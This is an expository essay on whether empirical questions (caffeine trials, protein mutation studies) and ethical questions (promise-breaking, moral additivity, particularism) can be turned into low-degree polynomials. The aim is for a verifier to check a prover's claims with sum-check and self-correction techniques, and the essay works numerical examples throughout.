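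Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, designed its FrontierCode benchmark to assess whether a maintainer would merge each change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers. The criteria include correct behavior, keeping existing features working, clean style and respect for the project's conventions.

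A list of criteria makes part of the decision mechanical. If a change must pass the tests and meet ten criteria, we can arithmetize the "and" that joins these conditions. But deciding whether a change respects a project's conventions still takes an opinion, like J in the earlier rule, and the verifier would again need that opinion's value at a non-Boolean point.

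## Empirical questions: recorded data, unrecorded facts and interacting causes

The question of whether caffeine improves learning in college students is hard to put into a formula because answering it takes opinions, as well as facts that nobody has recorded. This is true even though the answer does not depend on what anyone wants, unlike the answer to whether maintainers should merge a change.

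### The caffeine question, step by step

Brown-Cohen and Irving's caffeine example, from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of existing ones. It has five steps:

| Step | What it needs | Can we arithmetize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find studies of caffeine and learning in college students | A fixed collection of papers and an exact search rule | Yes |
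| Keep randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks | Recorded facts about each study | Yes |
| Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws | An opinion on each study | No |
| Combine the results with a random-effects model | The reported numbers | Yes |
| Use meta-regression to look for reasons why the studies disagree | The reported numbers and features of each study | Yes |

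A random-effects model allows the true effect of caffeine to differ from study to study. It averages the reported effects and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Suppose three trials report that caffeine raised exam scores by 6, 1 and 0 points, with weights of 2, 3 and 5. Let J1 be 1 if the reviewer finds no clear flaw in the first trial and 0 otherwise, and likewise for J2 and J3. The combined effect is

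(12J1 + 3J2 + 0J3) / (2J1 + 3J2 + 5J3).

If all three trials are sound, this is 15/10 = 1.5 points. If the reviewer rejects the first trial and the weights stay the same, it is 3/8, or about 0.4 points. The prover can state the result of the division, and the verifier can check it by multiplying. But the verifier also needs the extension of the reviewer's opinions at a random point, and with 1,000 trials, the reviewer would again have to judge nearly all of them to provide it.

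Brown-Cohen and Irving also consider a researcher who asks only whether caffeine improves learning. The AI system then has to write the plan, justify each step and carry it out. Somebody has to judge whether the justifications are sound, including whether exam results are a good measure of learning and whether six weeks is long enough.

Even a perfect meta-analysis gives only an estimate. The effect of caffeine on a student is the difference between the exam scores they would get with and without it. Nobody can observe both scores for the same student on the same exam. A trial with 200 students therefore records only 200 of the 400 scores we would need, and the other 200 can never be recorded.

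Assigning caffeine at random lets the researcher estimate the average effect anyway. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each group has 100 students, the margin of error is about 2.8 points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 77,000 students per group, and no number of students would reduce it to zero.

### What a database can certify

The published results are easier to handle because they form a fixed table. We can number the records in binary and use the digits as coordinates. Suppose there are eight trials, and only those numbered (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0) reported a benefit. This table is the same as the one for the defect rule, so its multilinear extension at (5,7,3) is again 12 modulo 17, but here the coordinates only identify the record and don't describe the trial.

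Computing one value of the extension takes time proportional to the size of the database. For a million records, which have 20-digit binary addresses, it takes about 3 million additions and multiplications. A computer that does a billion of these per second needs a few milliseconds, or about three seconds for a billion records. The table of verdicts on 40 features was impractical to compile because someone would have had to make a trillion judgements, whereas the entries in a database already exist.

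The verifier doesn't have to store the database. It can secretly choose its random point in advance, read through the records once, add up their weighted values and keep only the total. It then uses the point's coordinates as its random numbers in the sum-check protocol, announcing them one at a time. This saves work when computing on the data would take much longer than reading it.

Chen and colleagues, who designed a proof protocol for such databases, give the web as an example. The web changes constantly, so the prover and verifier would have to agree on one copy. Otherwise, an honest prover could fail because someone had edited a page.

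The proof certifies only the contents of the records. The verifier will almost certainly catch a prover that changes a record, but it cannot detect that a researcher typed a 0 as a 1, or invented the data, before the database was complete. Unpublished studies have no address in the database. If five more trials found no benefit and went unpublished, it would still be true that three of the eight *recorded* trials reported a benefit, and the verifier would be right to accept a proof of it.

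Many of the facts we care about have never been measured. Suppose 13 yes/no conditions, such as whether a student slept well or drinks coffee every day, might change the effect of caffeine. There are then 2^13 = 8,192 kinds of student, and no ordinary trial could include enough of each. We would need a formula to predict caffeine's effect under combinations nobody has tested. Scientists often look for one by assuming that causes combine in simple ways.

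### Single effects, pairs and triples

Suppose students' average exam scores are 60 with neither caffeine nor a good night's sleep, 66 with caffeine alone, 70 with sleep alone, and 71 with both. If c and s are 1 when the student had caffeine and sleep, the average score is

60 + 6c + 10s − 5cs.

Caffeine adds 6 points and sleep adds 10, but together they add 11, which is 5 less than the sum. This difference of −5 is a pairwise interaction. A three-way interaction measures how much a pairwise interaction changes when a third condition is present, and so on for larger groups.

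With n conditions, the full expansion has 2^n coefficients, as many as there are combinations, so it can fit any table exactly. It is the multilinear extension in ordinary numbers, with the brackets multiplied out. It becomes useful for prediction when most coefficients are zero. For 13 conditions, a formula with only a constant, single effects and pairwise effects has 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 coefficients instead of 8,192.

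The sizes of the coefficients depend on how we code the conditions. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, give the example of an outcome that is 1 if two conditions are both present and 0 otherwise. If we code absence as 0 and presence as 1, the formula is x1x2, with no single effects. If we code them as −1 and 1, it becomes

(1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2) / 4.

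The coefficients in the first formula describe changes from the case where both conditions are absent, while those in the second describe averages over all cases. In the second formula, the single effects explain two thirds of the variation, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the outcomes. Both formulas give the same four outcomes, and both need the pairwise term to do so.

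### Proteins with every combination measured

Biologists can make 8,192 chosen variants of a protein, though nobody could do the same with students. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation can replace one amino acid with another. In *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019) studied two versions of a fluorescent protein, one blue and one deep red, that differ by 13 mutations. ("Epistasis" means interactions between mutations.) They made all 8,192 combinations of these mutations and put them into bacteria, with a DNA barcode to identify each one. A machine then selected the brightest 1% of cells in each colour. They gave a variant a higher brightness score the more common it was among those cells relative to its share of all the cells.

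Some of the interactions were large. In one starting variant, the mutation Y197R reduced the brightness score by 0.57, from 0.85 to 0.28. When a second mutation was present, Y197R raised the score by 0.49, so the pairwise interaction was 0.49 + 0.57 = 1.06. Adding a third mutation almost eliminated this interaction.

Averaging over all the combinations, Poelwijk and colleagues found 260 statistically significant terms, some involving seven mutations. Together they explained 98% of the variation in brightness. The best 48 explained 94%, but a formula with all the single effects and pairwise interactions but nothing higher explained only 87%. So a short formula could predict brightness well, but it had to include some higher-order interactions.

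Park, Metzger and Thornton, in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024), reached a different conclusion from 20 datasets, including this one. They first added up the effects to get a score s, then converted the score into a predicted measurement with an S-shaped curve:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s)).

L and U are the lowest and highest values that the measurement can take. With this curve, single effects and pairs explained at least 92% of the variation in every dataset, with a median of 96%. Without the curve, the median was 87%. For the fluorescent protein, single effects explained 57% and pairs another 38%.

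The curve made the biggest difference for an antibody with 65,536 variants, 99.9% of which bound one flu protein too weakly for the experiment to measure. Single effects explained 1% of the variation without the curve and 97% with it. When an antibody already binds too weakly to detect, most mutations appear to do nothing, and a formula without the curve has to use interactions to describe this.

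Other experiments also support simple formulas. According to *The genetic architecture of protein stability* (2024), adding up the effects of single mutations on a protein's folding energy predicts its stability very well, even with tens of mutations. One set of 34 mutations had about 17 billion combinations, so the experimenters could measure only a sample. In *Protein design using structure-based residue preferences* (2024), a model with single effects and a curve explained 78–95% of the variation in several datasets. Albert Escobedo, who worked on later experiments with a family of protein parts called SH3 domains, called the rules of their stability "more like Lego than Jenga", according to *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025).

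Finding a simple formula can still take many measurements. For the antibody that rarely bound, ten single effects explained 90% of the variation, but Park and colleagues needed about 16,000 randomly chosen variants to identify them. Another antibody had the same number of variants, but nearly all of them gave measurable results, and 99 were enough. Across all datasets except three very small ones, the median requirement was 5% of all combinations, which would be 55 billion combinations for 40 mutations.

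### Which scale is right?

The number of interactions depends on the scale of measurement. If each of two mutations doubles a protein's brightness, the brightness might be 1 with neither mutation, 2 with either one and 4 with both. Adding the single effects predicts 3 for the double mutant, so there is an interaction of 1. On a logarithmic scale, the effects add exactly and the interaction disappears.

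Dupic and colleagues, whose team originally measured several of the datasets, object to choosing the scale by fitting a curve. Some of the datasets record binding energies, which should already be additive according to basic physics, so a fitted curve might hide real interactions. They simulated a protein with 12 mutations, four pairwise interactions and no curve. When they fitted only the effects of single mutations, the errors formed a pattern that is easy to mistake for a limit on the measurement.

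They also argue that the share of variation explained is a poor measure of how important interactions are. In another simulation, they gave single effects, pairwise interactions and three-way interactions the same total size. Adding the three-way terms to the formula barely improved its fit, although these interactions could greatly affect which mutations evolution favours.

Park and colleagues replied in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024) that researchers calculate binding energies, rather than measuring them directly, from experiments that cannot detect very weak or very strong binding, so the energies can have the same problem at the extremes. In simulations with realistic interactions and no curve in the data, fitting a curve did not hide the interactions. They also argued that many of the large high-order terms in earlier work came from a method that magnifies measurement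 errors.

The two groups mostly agree on how well low-order formulas predict these measurements, but disagree about what the remaining terms mean. These terms matter to a verifier even if they are small and have no biological meaning, because the sum-check protocol requires exact values.

### From a good fit to an exact answer

Suppose half of a protein's variants are bright, recorded as 1, and half are dark, recorded as 0. The variance is 1/4. A formula that explains 96% of the variation has an average squared error of 0.01, so its predictions are typically off by about 0.1. Most biologists would be satisfied with a prediction of 0.9 for a bright variant, but the verifier's polynomial has to equal exactly 1.

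In 14 of the 20 datasets, between 0.02% and 2% of the variants also differed from the prediction by more than a fifth of the measurement's range. For 8,192 variants, 2% is about 164. A single wrong entry changes the multilinear extension at nearly every point over a large field.

The verifier could use the fitted formula as its polynomial. The formula has 92 coefficients, so it is easy to evaluate, and a prover could use the sum-check protocol to prove claims about its predictions. Laboratory experiments would still be needed to check whether those predictions are right about the protein.

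Laboratory measurements also vary when repeated. Park and colleagues included only datasets in which repeated measurements agreed closely, but even these did not agree perfectly. A recorded table of brightness scores has determinate entries, but repeating the experiment will produce a slightly different table and therefore a different extension.

It's also unclear how far the protein results apply to other questions. Most of the experiments varied a few positions and kept the rest of the protein the same. Park and colleagues suggest that more high-order interactions might appear if the mutations could make the protein fold into different shapes. Students differ in far more ways than these protein variants do, and researchers can't vary a few of those differences while holding the rest constant.

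### How a pass mark creates interactions

If the outcome is yes or no, we could round the formula's predictions to 0 or 1. This removes the small errors, but rounding applies a threshold, which can turn a simple sum into a function with interactions of the highest possible order.

Suppose a student would score 51 on an exam, and caffeine, a good night's sleep and an extra day of revision each add exactly 5 points. The score is 51 + 5(x1 + x2 + x3), with no interactions. The pass mark is 60. One aid gives 56, which fails, and two give 61, which passes. The student therefore passes if at least two of the three aids are present, as if the aids were taking a majority vote. The polynomial for passing is

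x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − 2x1x2x3.

It is the same polynomial as the one for overflow in the adding function. Caffeine changes the result only if exactly one of the other two aids is present, because the student fails with neither and passes with both, regardless of caffeine.

Averaged over all eight cases, single effects explain 75% of the variation in who passes, pairs explain none, and the three-way interaction explains the other 25%. With 13 aids and a pass mark of seven, single effects explain 66%. When the variables are coded as 0s and 1s, the term that multiplies all 13 has a coefficient of 924. Yet adding up the points and comparing the total with the pass mark gives the right answer in all 8,192 cases.

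The same effect can mislead biologists. The fluorescent protein could acquire its 13 mutations in about 6.2 billion orders, and Poelwijk and colleagues found that it stays bright throughout in only about 0.002% of them. All these routes pass through a narrow bottleneck, which they attributed to interactions between the mutations. In *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025), Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues simulated proteins in which the effects of mutations add up and a nonlinear curve converts the total into how well the protein works. With suitable settings, these simulations usually produced bottlenecks too. Any such curve can be expanded into interactions, but Schulte and colleagues recommend fitting the curve first because describing it takes far fewer numbers.

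As with parity, high-order interactions alone are not a problem for the verifier, because a short circuit can add up the points and compare the total with the pass mark. For three aids, the polynomial's value at (5,7,3) is −139, or 14 modulo 17.

But the verifier must know the rule exactly to use this polynomial. Suppose caffeine adds 3 points for this student instead of 5. Caffeine and one other aid now give a failing score of 59, while sleep and revision still give a passing 61. The student passes only with both sleep and revision, so the polynomial becomes x2x3. Its value at (5,7,3) is 21, or 4 modulo 17. A trial with 100 students in each group and a margin of error of 2.8 points could not reliably distinguish an average effect of 3 points from one of 5, and it would provide even less information about this particular student.

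## Ethical questions: whether reasons combine in separable terms

"Was it permissible to break this promise?" is a yes/no question, so a complete table of answers to it would have a low-degree extension like any other. Suppose we describe each broken promise by three features. Let d be 1 if someone extracted the promise by threats, i be 1 if the promised act was immoral, and e be 1 if keeping the promise would have meant leaving an injured person without help. If breaking the promise is permissible whenever at least one of these is present, the polynomial is

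1 − (1 − d)(1 − i)(1 − e).

At (5,7,3) it equals 49, which is 15 modulo 17.

Few moral philosophers would accept this rule as it stands. Some would add exceptions or choose different features, and some think no rule of this kind could be complete. They disagree partly about whether each feature contributes separately to the verdict.

### Adding up moral factors

The simplest view is that it does. We give every feature a weight and add up the weights of those that are present:

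c0 + c1x1 + c2x2 + ... + cnxn.

This is a polynomial of degree 1. Philosophers often rely on it without saying so when they compare two cases that differ in only one respect.

James Rachels made such a comparison in 1975, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) recounts. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels judged that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

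Shelly Kagan objected in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that this conclusion follows only if moral factors combine by addition. Let k be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and let m be 1 if the agent wants the victim dead and 0 otherwise. If an act's badness is a + bk + cm, Smith's act is worse than Jones's by b. If the two acts are equally bad, b is 0, and killing is never in itself worse than letting die.

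With an interaction term, the badness is a + bk + cm + rkm. Smith and Jones both want the victim dead, so the difference between them is b + r. If b is 4 and r is −4, Smith is no worse than Jones, but killing is 4 points worse than letting die whenever the agent does not want the death. We can't tell from Rachels's pair of cases whether this is so.

Kagan also argued that we could describe another pair of cases, just as well matched, in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If Rachels's pair settled the general question, so would this one, and killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. He also asked why moral factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function.

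### Whether a sum works depends on the features

According to a view inspired by Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates this with a value of 6 for a virtuous and happy person, 4 for a virtuous and unhappy one, 2 for a vicious and unhappy one and 0 for a vicious and happy one. If g is 1 for virtue and h is 1 for happiness, the value is

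2 + 2g − 2h + 4gh.

Happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one, so it has no single weight.

The philosopher Graham Oddie noticed that the interaction disappears if we replace happiness with desert. Let j be 1 if people get what they deserve, that is, if they are virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. The same four values then equal 4g + 2j. A defender of additivity can therefore say that an interaction is a sign of badly chosen features. Keeling reports in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that the philosopher Roger Crisp thinks the aim of moral theory is to find the features that do add up.

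But such features may not exist. Suppose that virtue and happiness together are good and the other three combinations are equally bad. There are only three ways to describe the four cases with two independent yes/no features, and none makes the values additive. The polynomial is still very short, since it is a constant plus a multiple of gh.

Brown concludes that additivity is compatible with any values for whole cases, as long as we don't count overlapping parts twice. In the Kantian example, we can give a value of −2 to the fact that someone is not both virtuous and happy, and values of 0, 2 and 4 to the facts that they are not in the second, third and fourth cases. For a virtuous and happy person, the last three facts hold, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The totals for the other cases are also correct. This method always works, but it needs as many values as there are cases.

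### From a score to a verdict

Adding up reasons gives a score, but we still need a rule to turn that score into a verdict. Keeling examines the view that an act is permissible if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. He codes each feature as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies that value by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with zero.

This model cannot represent some simple rules. In an example that Keeling takes from John Horty, heat alone or rain alone is a reason not to go running, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose we should run if it is both hot and rainy, or neither. If heat has weight v and rain has weight w, heat alone must give a negative total, so v − w < 0. Rain alone must too, so w − v < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

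Keeling's main objection concerns even simpler rules. If you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people, and giving it would also be kind, either reason is enough, so the rule is "or". In other cases, an act is permissible only if two conditions both hold, so the rule is "and". When the two features have equal weights and only one is present, the total is zero. If zero counts as permissible, the model can represent "or" but not "and". If it doesn't, the model can represent "and" but not "or". We could add a constant to the total, but the two rules need different constants.

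The same two facts can even call for both rules. A witness saw one defendant enter a bank but not the other. Whether the witness should say yes depends on whether the court asked about both defendants or about either. If x and y record whom the witness saw and q is 1 when the court asks about both, the answer is

qxy + (1 − q)(x + y − xy).

The question the court asked is another feature of the case. Once we include it, the example is a problem for a weighted sum but not for arithmetization.

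### Reasons that change sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy defends the "holism of reasons", on which a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, an act's being illegal is normally a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest at a law that should not exist.

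Dancy thinks that other reasons behave in the same way. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, you have a reason to believe that it is blue. Let r be 1 if the thing looks red and 0 if it looks blue, and let t be 1 if you have taken the drug. If red and blue are the only possibilities, "it is red" becomes

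r + t − 2rt.

This is parity, the function from the light-switch example, with two switches instead of 40. The effect of each switch depends on all the others, so it is hard to imagine a more holistic rule, yet parity has a short formula. Holism therefore rules out a polynomial of degree 1, but it does not by itself rule out a short formula, which is all the verifier needs for a usable extension.

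Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, have made a similar point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a reason could count for an act in one case and against it in another, in regular ways that a principle could describe. They read Kant as holding that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if it is consistent with his supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing. In *Particularism and the structure of reasons* (2006), Piller accepts holism but argues that underlying principles explain it best.

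Brad Hooker and others propose instead that a feature and its conditions are parts of one larger reason. On this view, the reason to keep your word is that you promised, nobody threatened you, and the promised act is not immoral. Let p be 1 if you promised, d be 1 if you were threatened, and i be 1 if the act is immoral, with each 0 otherwise. The whole reason is then the product p(1 − d)(1 − i).

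Dancy replies that the absence of threats only *enables* your promise to be a reason to do what you promised, and is not itself a reason. He also argues that if reasons are holistic, any principle that happened to fit them would be a "cosmic accident".

These replies matter if we want to know why an act is wrong. But the polynomial is the same whether we call the absence of threats a reason or an enabling condition. A formula that matches the table by accident also works as well as one that explains it. Exceptions add little to the degree, since each one only adds another factor to the product.

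### When no finite list is enough

Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, interprets some particularists as holding that no finite formula describes how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict, and that no finite number of principles could capture morality.

If the relevant features were a finite list of yes/no facts, a finite formula would exist, because we could write out the multilinear extension of the table. A particularist must therefore say either that the list never ends or that the formula is far too long to be useful, and in both cases the verifier would fail.

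Most philosophers on both sides accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, which implies that some function connects the non-moral facts to the moral ones. But they generally agree that this function is not a moral principle, because it may be little more than an enormous list of cases joined by "or". The table of verdicts is such a list, so it cannot replace a short formula.

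The list of features could be very long. McKeever and Ridge point out in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) that combining holism with particularism suggests that an enormous range of considerations can be reasons. One of Dancy's examples is a promise not to keep your next three promises. To judge whether you should keep the next one, we need to know what you promised before, so the encoding has to include the content of other promises.

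Berker objects that strong particularism leaves the idea of a reason without any clear meaning. He compares it to a version of physics in which the force between two particles depends on all the other particles, and in which no formula gives the total force. It would be unclear what it meant to say that one particle exerts a force on another. Lechler, in *Particularists' Reasons for Action*, responds to Berker and considers a rule that isn't additive but can still be written in one line. Under this rule, the strengths of two reasons add up, except that the total falls by 500 when the first has a strength of exactly 10.

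McKeever and Ridge have another argument for a finite list. Wise people can judge new situations reliably, which they think would be impossible unless a finite number of reasons and conditions interacted in regular ways. Mark Schroeder replies that this overestimates how far anyone's wisdom extends. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, the wise person may not be able to state the rules, just as most people can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to say which rule it breaks.

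### Multilinear utility

Decision theory offers the best reason to hope for a manageable formula. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa studied when we can measure a person's preferences one attribute at a time and then combine the results.

Suppose someone cares about how fully they keep a promise, y, and how much help an injured stranger receives, z, either of which can be partial. Then y is "utility independent" of z if the person's choices among gambles over y do not depend on the fixed level of z. For example, if they prefer keeping half the promise for certain to a coin toss between keeping all of it and none, they must prefer this whether the stranger receives full help or none. The theorem also requires the same condition with y and z exchanged.

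A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The choices among gambles determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit. So if the choices over y are the same for every z, changing z can only shift or stretch the utility scale for y. The total utility is therefore a straight-line function of that scale. It is also a straight-line function of the scale for z, which makes it multilinear:

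u(y, z) = a·uY(y) + b·uZ(z) + (1 − a − b)·uY(y)·uZ(z).

Each scale runs from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The constant a is the utility of keeping the promise fully while giving no help, and b is the utility of giving full help while breaking the promise completely.

Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for the interaction. If the person scores 0.5 for keeping the promise and 0.8 for helping, the utility is 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.63. With ten levels of each attribute there are 100 combinations, but we can calculate all their utilities from only 18 numbers, which are a, b and the eight intermediate values on each scale.

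The interaction disappears only under a stronger condition, additive independence, which requires the person to care about the chances of each level of y and each level of z, but not about which levels occur together. Such a person would be indifferent between a coin toss for "both or neither" and a coin toss for "only the promise or only the help". The person in our example prefers the first toss, because its average utility is 0.5 and the second's is 0.4.

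Keeney and Raiffa regarded utility independence as reasonable in many practical problems and additive independence as much more restrictive. Analysts check both by asking the decision-maker about particular gambles. Utility independence can fail in ordinary moral situations. For example, someone who has completely broken their promise may feel they must at least make sure they help the stranger, and so refuse a gamble they would otherwise accept.

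The general multilinear form can also have too many constants. With n attributes it has 2^n − 2, which is more than a million for 20 attributes. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the form reduces to a sum or product with only one constant for each attribute.

For yes/no features, utility independence means only that the better value stays better whatever the other features are. The Kantian example violates it, because happiness is better for one person and worse for another. The example still has a multilinear formula, because every yes/no table has one. For graded attributes, the straight-line argument still holds if preferences over one attribute reverse completely at some levels of the other, because the line then slopes downwards. So here too, a reason can count in favour in some cases and against in others without necessarily ruling out a multilinear formula.

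But the theorem is about one person's preferences, and a person with terrible preferences could satisfy it. To reach a verdict on the promise, we would also have to compare the utilities of the available acts. A circuit can do that, but interviews give only rough values for constants such as 0.3, and a small error could reverse the verdict in a close case.

### Disputed features, missing verdicts and rival judges

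Before we look for a formula, we need a list of features, and moral theories disagree about what belongs on it. As Berker describes them, a simple utilitarian counts only the pleasure and pain that an act causes, whereas W. D. Ross's theory has seven kinds of duty, including a duty to keep promises. Two acts can cause the same pleasure and pain even if only one breaks a promise. The utilitarian's list gives both acts the same features, so on Ross's theory any table based on that list may be wrong about at least one of them.

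Even with an agreed list, some cases may have no determinate verdict, sometimes because the description is too vague. Brown discusses Michael Zimmerman's view that being "either virtuous or unhappy" has no determinate value, since it can be true in ways that differ in value. We can fix this vagueness by adding features to the description.

More detail may not help in other cases. A threat can be too mild to be clearly duress and too serious to ignore. Two reasons can also be incommensurable, meaning neither outweighs the other and they are not exactly equal. Each fully described case without a verdict leaves a gap in the table, which gives the extension a free parameter. If 1% of the cases with 40 features had no verdict, the extension would have about 11 billion free parameters.

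We could instead ask two questions: "Is it clearly permissible to break the promise?" and "Is it clearly wrong?" The answer for an undecided case is "no" to both, so we can complete each table without inventing a verdict. But the boundary between clear and unclear cases may be unclear too, and then the tables would still have gaps.

People may also disagree about the verdicts. Suppose breaking a promise would produce slightly more pleasure overall than keeping it. The utilitarian says breaking it is permissible, while a follower of Ross may say it is wrong. If they disagree about even one case, the verifier has to know whose table to use. A majority vote would produce a single table, but a proof about that table would show only what the majority thinks.

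### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the facts determine which verdicts belong in the table, so we don't have to choose between the utilitarian and the follower of Ross. When the two give conflicting verdicts, at least one of them is mistaken.

Realism does not guarantee that every case has a verdict, because the facts could leave some cases undecided. Nor does it provide a finite list of features. Berker treats realism as a basic assumption of the whole debate about particularism, and David McNaughton defends a form of realism that he thinks supports particularism. Moral facts could also follow a short formula that nobody has discovered.

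Without realism, we can still make the question definite by naming the person or community whose verdicts fill the table. The verifier would then need the extension of their judgement, just as it needed the extension of the code reviewer's judgement.

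## Using answers to related questions to correct an answer

Because the extension is a low-degree polynomial, it links the answers to different questions. If a judge is right about most questions, we may therefore be able to work out the right answer to one that the judge gets wrong. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of lecture notes, describes this as self-correction, which turns a program that is correct on most inputs into one that is correct on all of them.

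Suppose a program multiplies by 5 modulo 17 correctly for every input except 3. The function f(x) = 5x mod 17 satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) modulo 17, so we can find f(3) by picking a random r and subtracting the program's answer for r from its answer for 3 + r. If r is 9, the program correctly returns f(12) = 9 and f(9) = 11, and 9 − 11 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17, the correct value of f(3). The method fails only when one of the two inputs is 3, which happens for two of the 17 choices of r (0 and 3).

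Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method for numerical programs. They combined the corrector with a tester, which first checks whether the program is right often enough for the correction to work (Warmbrand, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, 2003).

### A random line through the question

Suppose a program computes the defect polynomial p modulo 17 but is wrong at 1% of the 4,913 points. We want to know whether the case (1,1,0) is defective, and that may be one of the points where the program is wrong. We draw a random direction, say (4,6,3), and take one, two, three and four steps from (1,1,0):

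| Steps | Point | Value of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5,7,3) | 12 |
| 2 | (9,13,6) | 16 |
| 3 | (13,2,9) | 3 |
| 4 | (0,8,12) | 14 |

Since p has total degree 3, its value after t steps is a polynomial g(t) of degree at most 3, and every such polynomial satisfies

g(0) = 4g(1) − 6g(2) + 4g(3) − g(4).

The right-hand side is 48 − 96 + 12 − 14 = −50, which is 1 modulo 17. So the case is defective, and we never queried the program on it.

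Each of the four points is uniformly random on its own, because two, three or four times a random direction is also a random direction. The program therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong at each point, and at most a 4% chance of being wrong at at least one of them. This holds for every starting point and every arrangement of the errors, as long as the program's answers do not depend on the direction we drew. If we draw five lines and take the majority result, the chance of error falls below 0.1%.

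A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 questions per line, a fact that Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, credit to Richard Lipton. If we ask more questions, we can tolerate more errors by looking for the polynomial that fits most of the answers. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) states a version that works even if the program is wrong at a quarter of all points, as long as the field is large compared with the square of the degree. This version gives the right value at every point with probability at least 2/3, and repeating it can raise that probability.

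This correction relies on the extension's values at non-Boolean points. Any eight verdicts have a multilinear extension, so we cannot infer anything about the eighth from the other seven, even if those are correct. The extension has many more values at non-Boolean points that depend on the same eight verdicts, and we can use them to recover a lost verdict. A reviewer who can judge only actual cases cannot provide these additional values.

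### Staying with actual cases

In *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*, Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2017) state that for a corrector of this kind, the answers to the related questions must determine the original answer, and each related question must be independent of the original one. They ask whether a corrector can meet both conditions using only Boolean points.

Correcting an answer is harder in ordinary numbers than with a whole field to choose from. A random case with 40 features usually has about 20 of them present, so a judge could be right about all such typical cases and still be wrong whenever nearly every feature is present, which is a tiny share of all cases. Bafna and colleagues prove that, even for a polynomial of degree 1, the number of questions needed to recover the value with every feature present grows with the number of features. The growth is slow,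 however. *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) gives a corrector for degree d that uses about (log n)^d questions for n features, ignoring smaller factors. It tolerates errors in just under 1/2^(d+1) of the cases, or about 6% for degree 3.

This method would suit a score with few interactions, such as the exam score that depended on caffeine and sleep. It suits few yes/no questions, because a yes/no function of degree 3 can depend on at most 12 features.

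Arithmetic modulo 2 also lets us ask only about actual cases, because its only numbers are 0 and 1. For the light with 40 switches, we choose two random sets of switches, A and B, and ask whether the light would be on if we flipped the switches in A, those in B, or those in exactly one of the two sets. The light is on in the original position exactly when an odd number of the three answers are "yes". Each question on its own is about a completely random position. Three questions are enough because parity has degree 1 modulo 2, although it has degree 40 in ordinary numbers.

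*Smooth Boolean functions are easy* describes a corrector, which implies that correcting an answer takes 2^(d+1) − 1 questions of this kind for a function of degree d modulo 2, or 15 for degree 3. But a rule that allows breaking a promise only if all of 20 conditions hold has degree 20 modulo 2. If those conditions are the only features, the other answers do not determine the missing one at all.

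### Paraphrases, changed details and sub-questions

People already compare answers to related questions when they doubt an answer. We can compare the usual kinds of related question with the points on a random line:

| Related question | Does it look random on its own? | Is there an exact rule for recovering the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Another point on a random line | Yes | Yes, if the polynomial has low degree |
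| A paraphrase | No | Yes, the answer should be the same |
| The same case with one detail changed | No | Rarely |
| The same case with about half its details changed at random | Yes | Only for special functions, such as parity |
| One part of the original question | No | Sometimes |

Paraphrasing a question doesn't change its correct answer, which is the simplest possible rule. A vote over paraphrases can remove errors caused by the wording, but it leaves errors about the case itself, because all the paraphrases are about the same case. If a reviewer misreads one wording in ten, independently each time, a majority vote over five wordings is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the reviewer has never heard of the attack that makes the code unsafe, every answer will be wrong, however many wordings are used.

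Changing a detail makes a new case, which the reviewer might judge correctly. To use that judgment to correct the original answer, we need to know how the change affects the verdict. Releasing a lock makes some code defective but doesn't change the verdict on other code. To know which, we need the verdict on the original code or a rule that already gives it. In the promise example, removing a threat may make a permissible act wrong, unless some other excuse remains.

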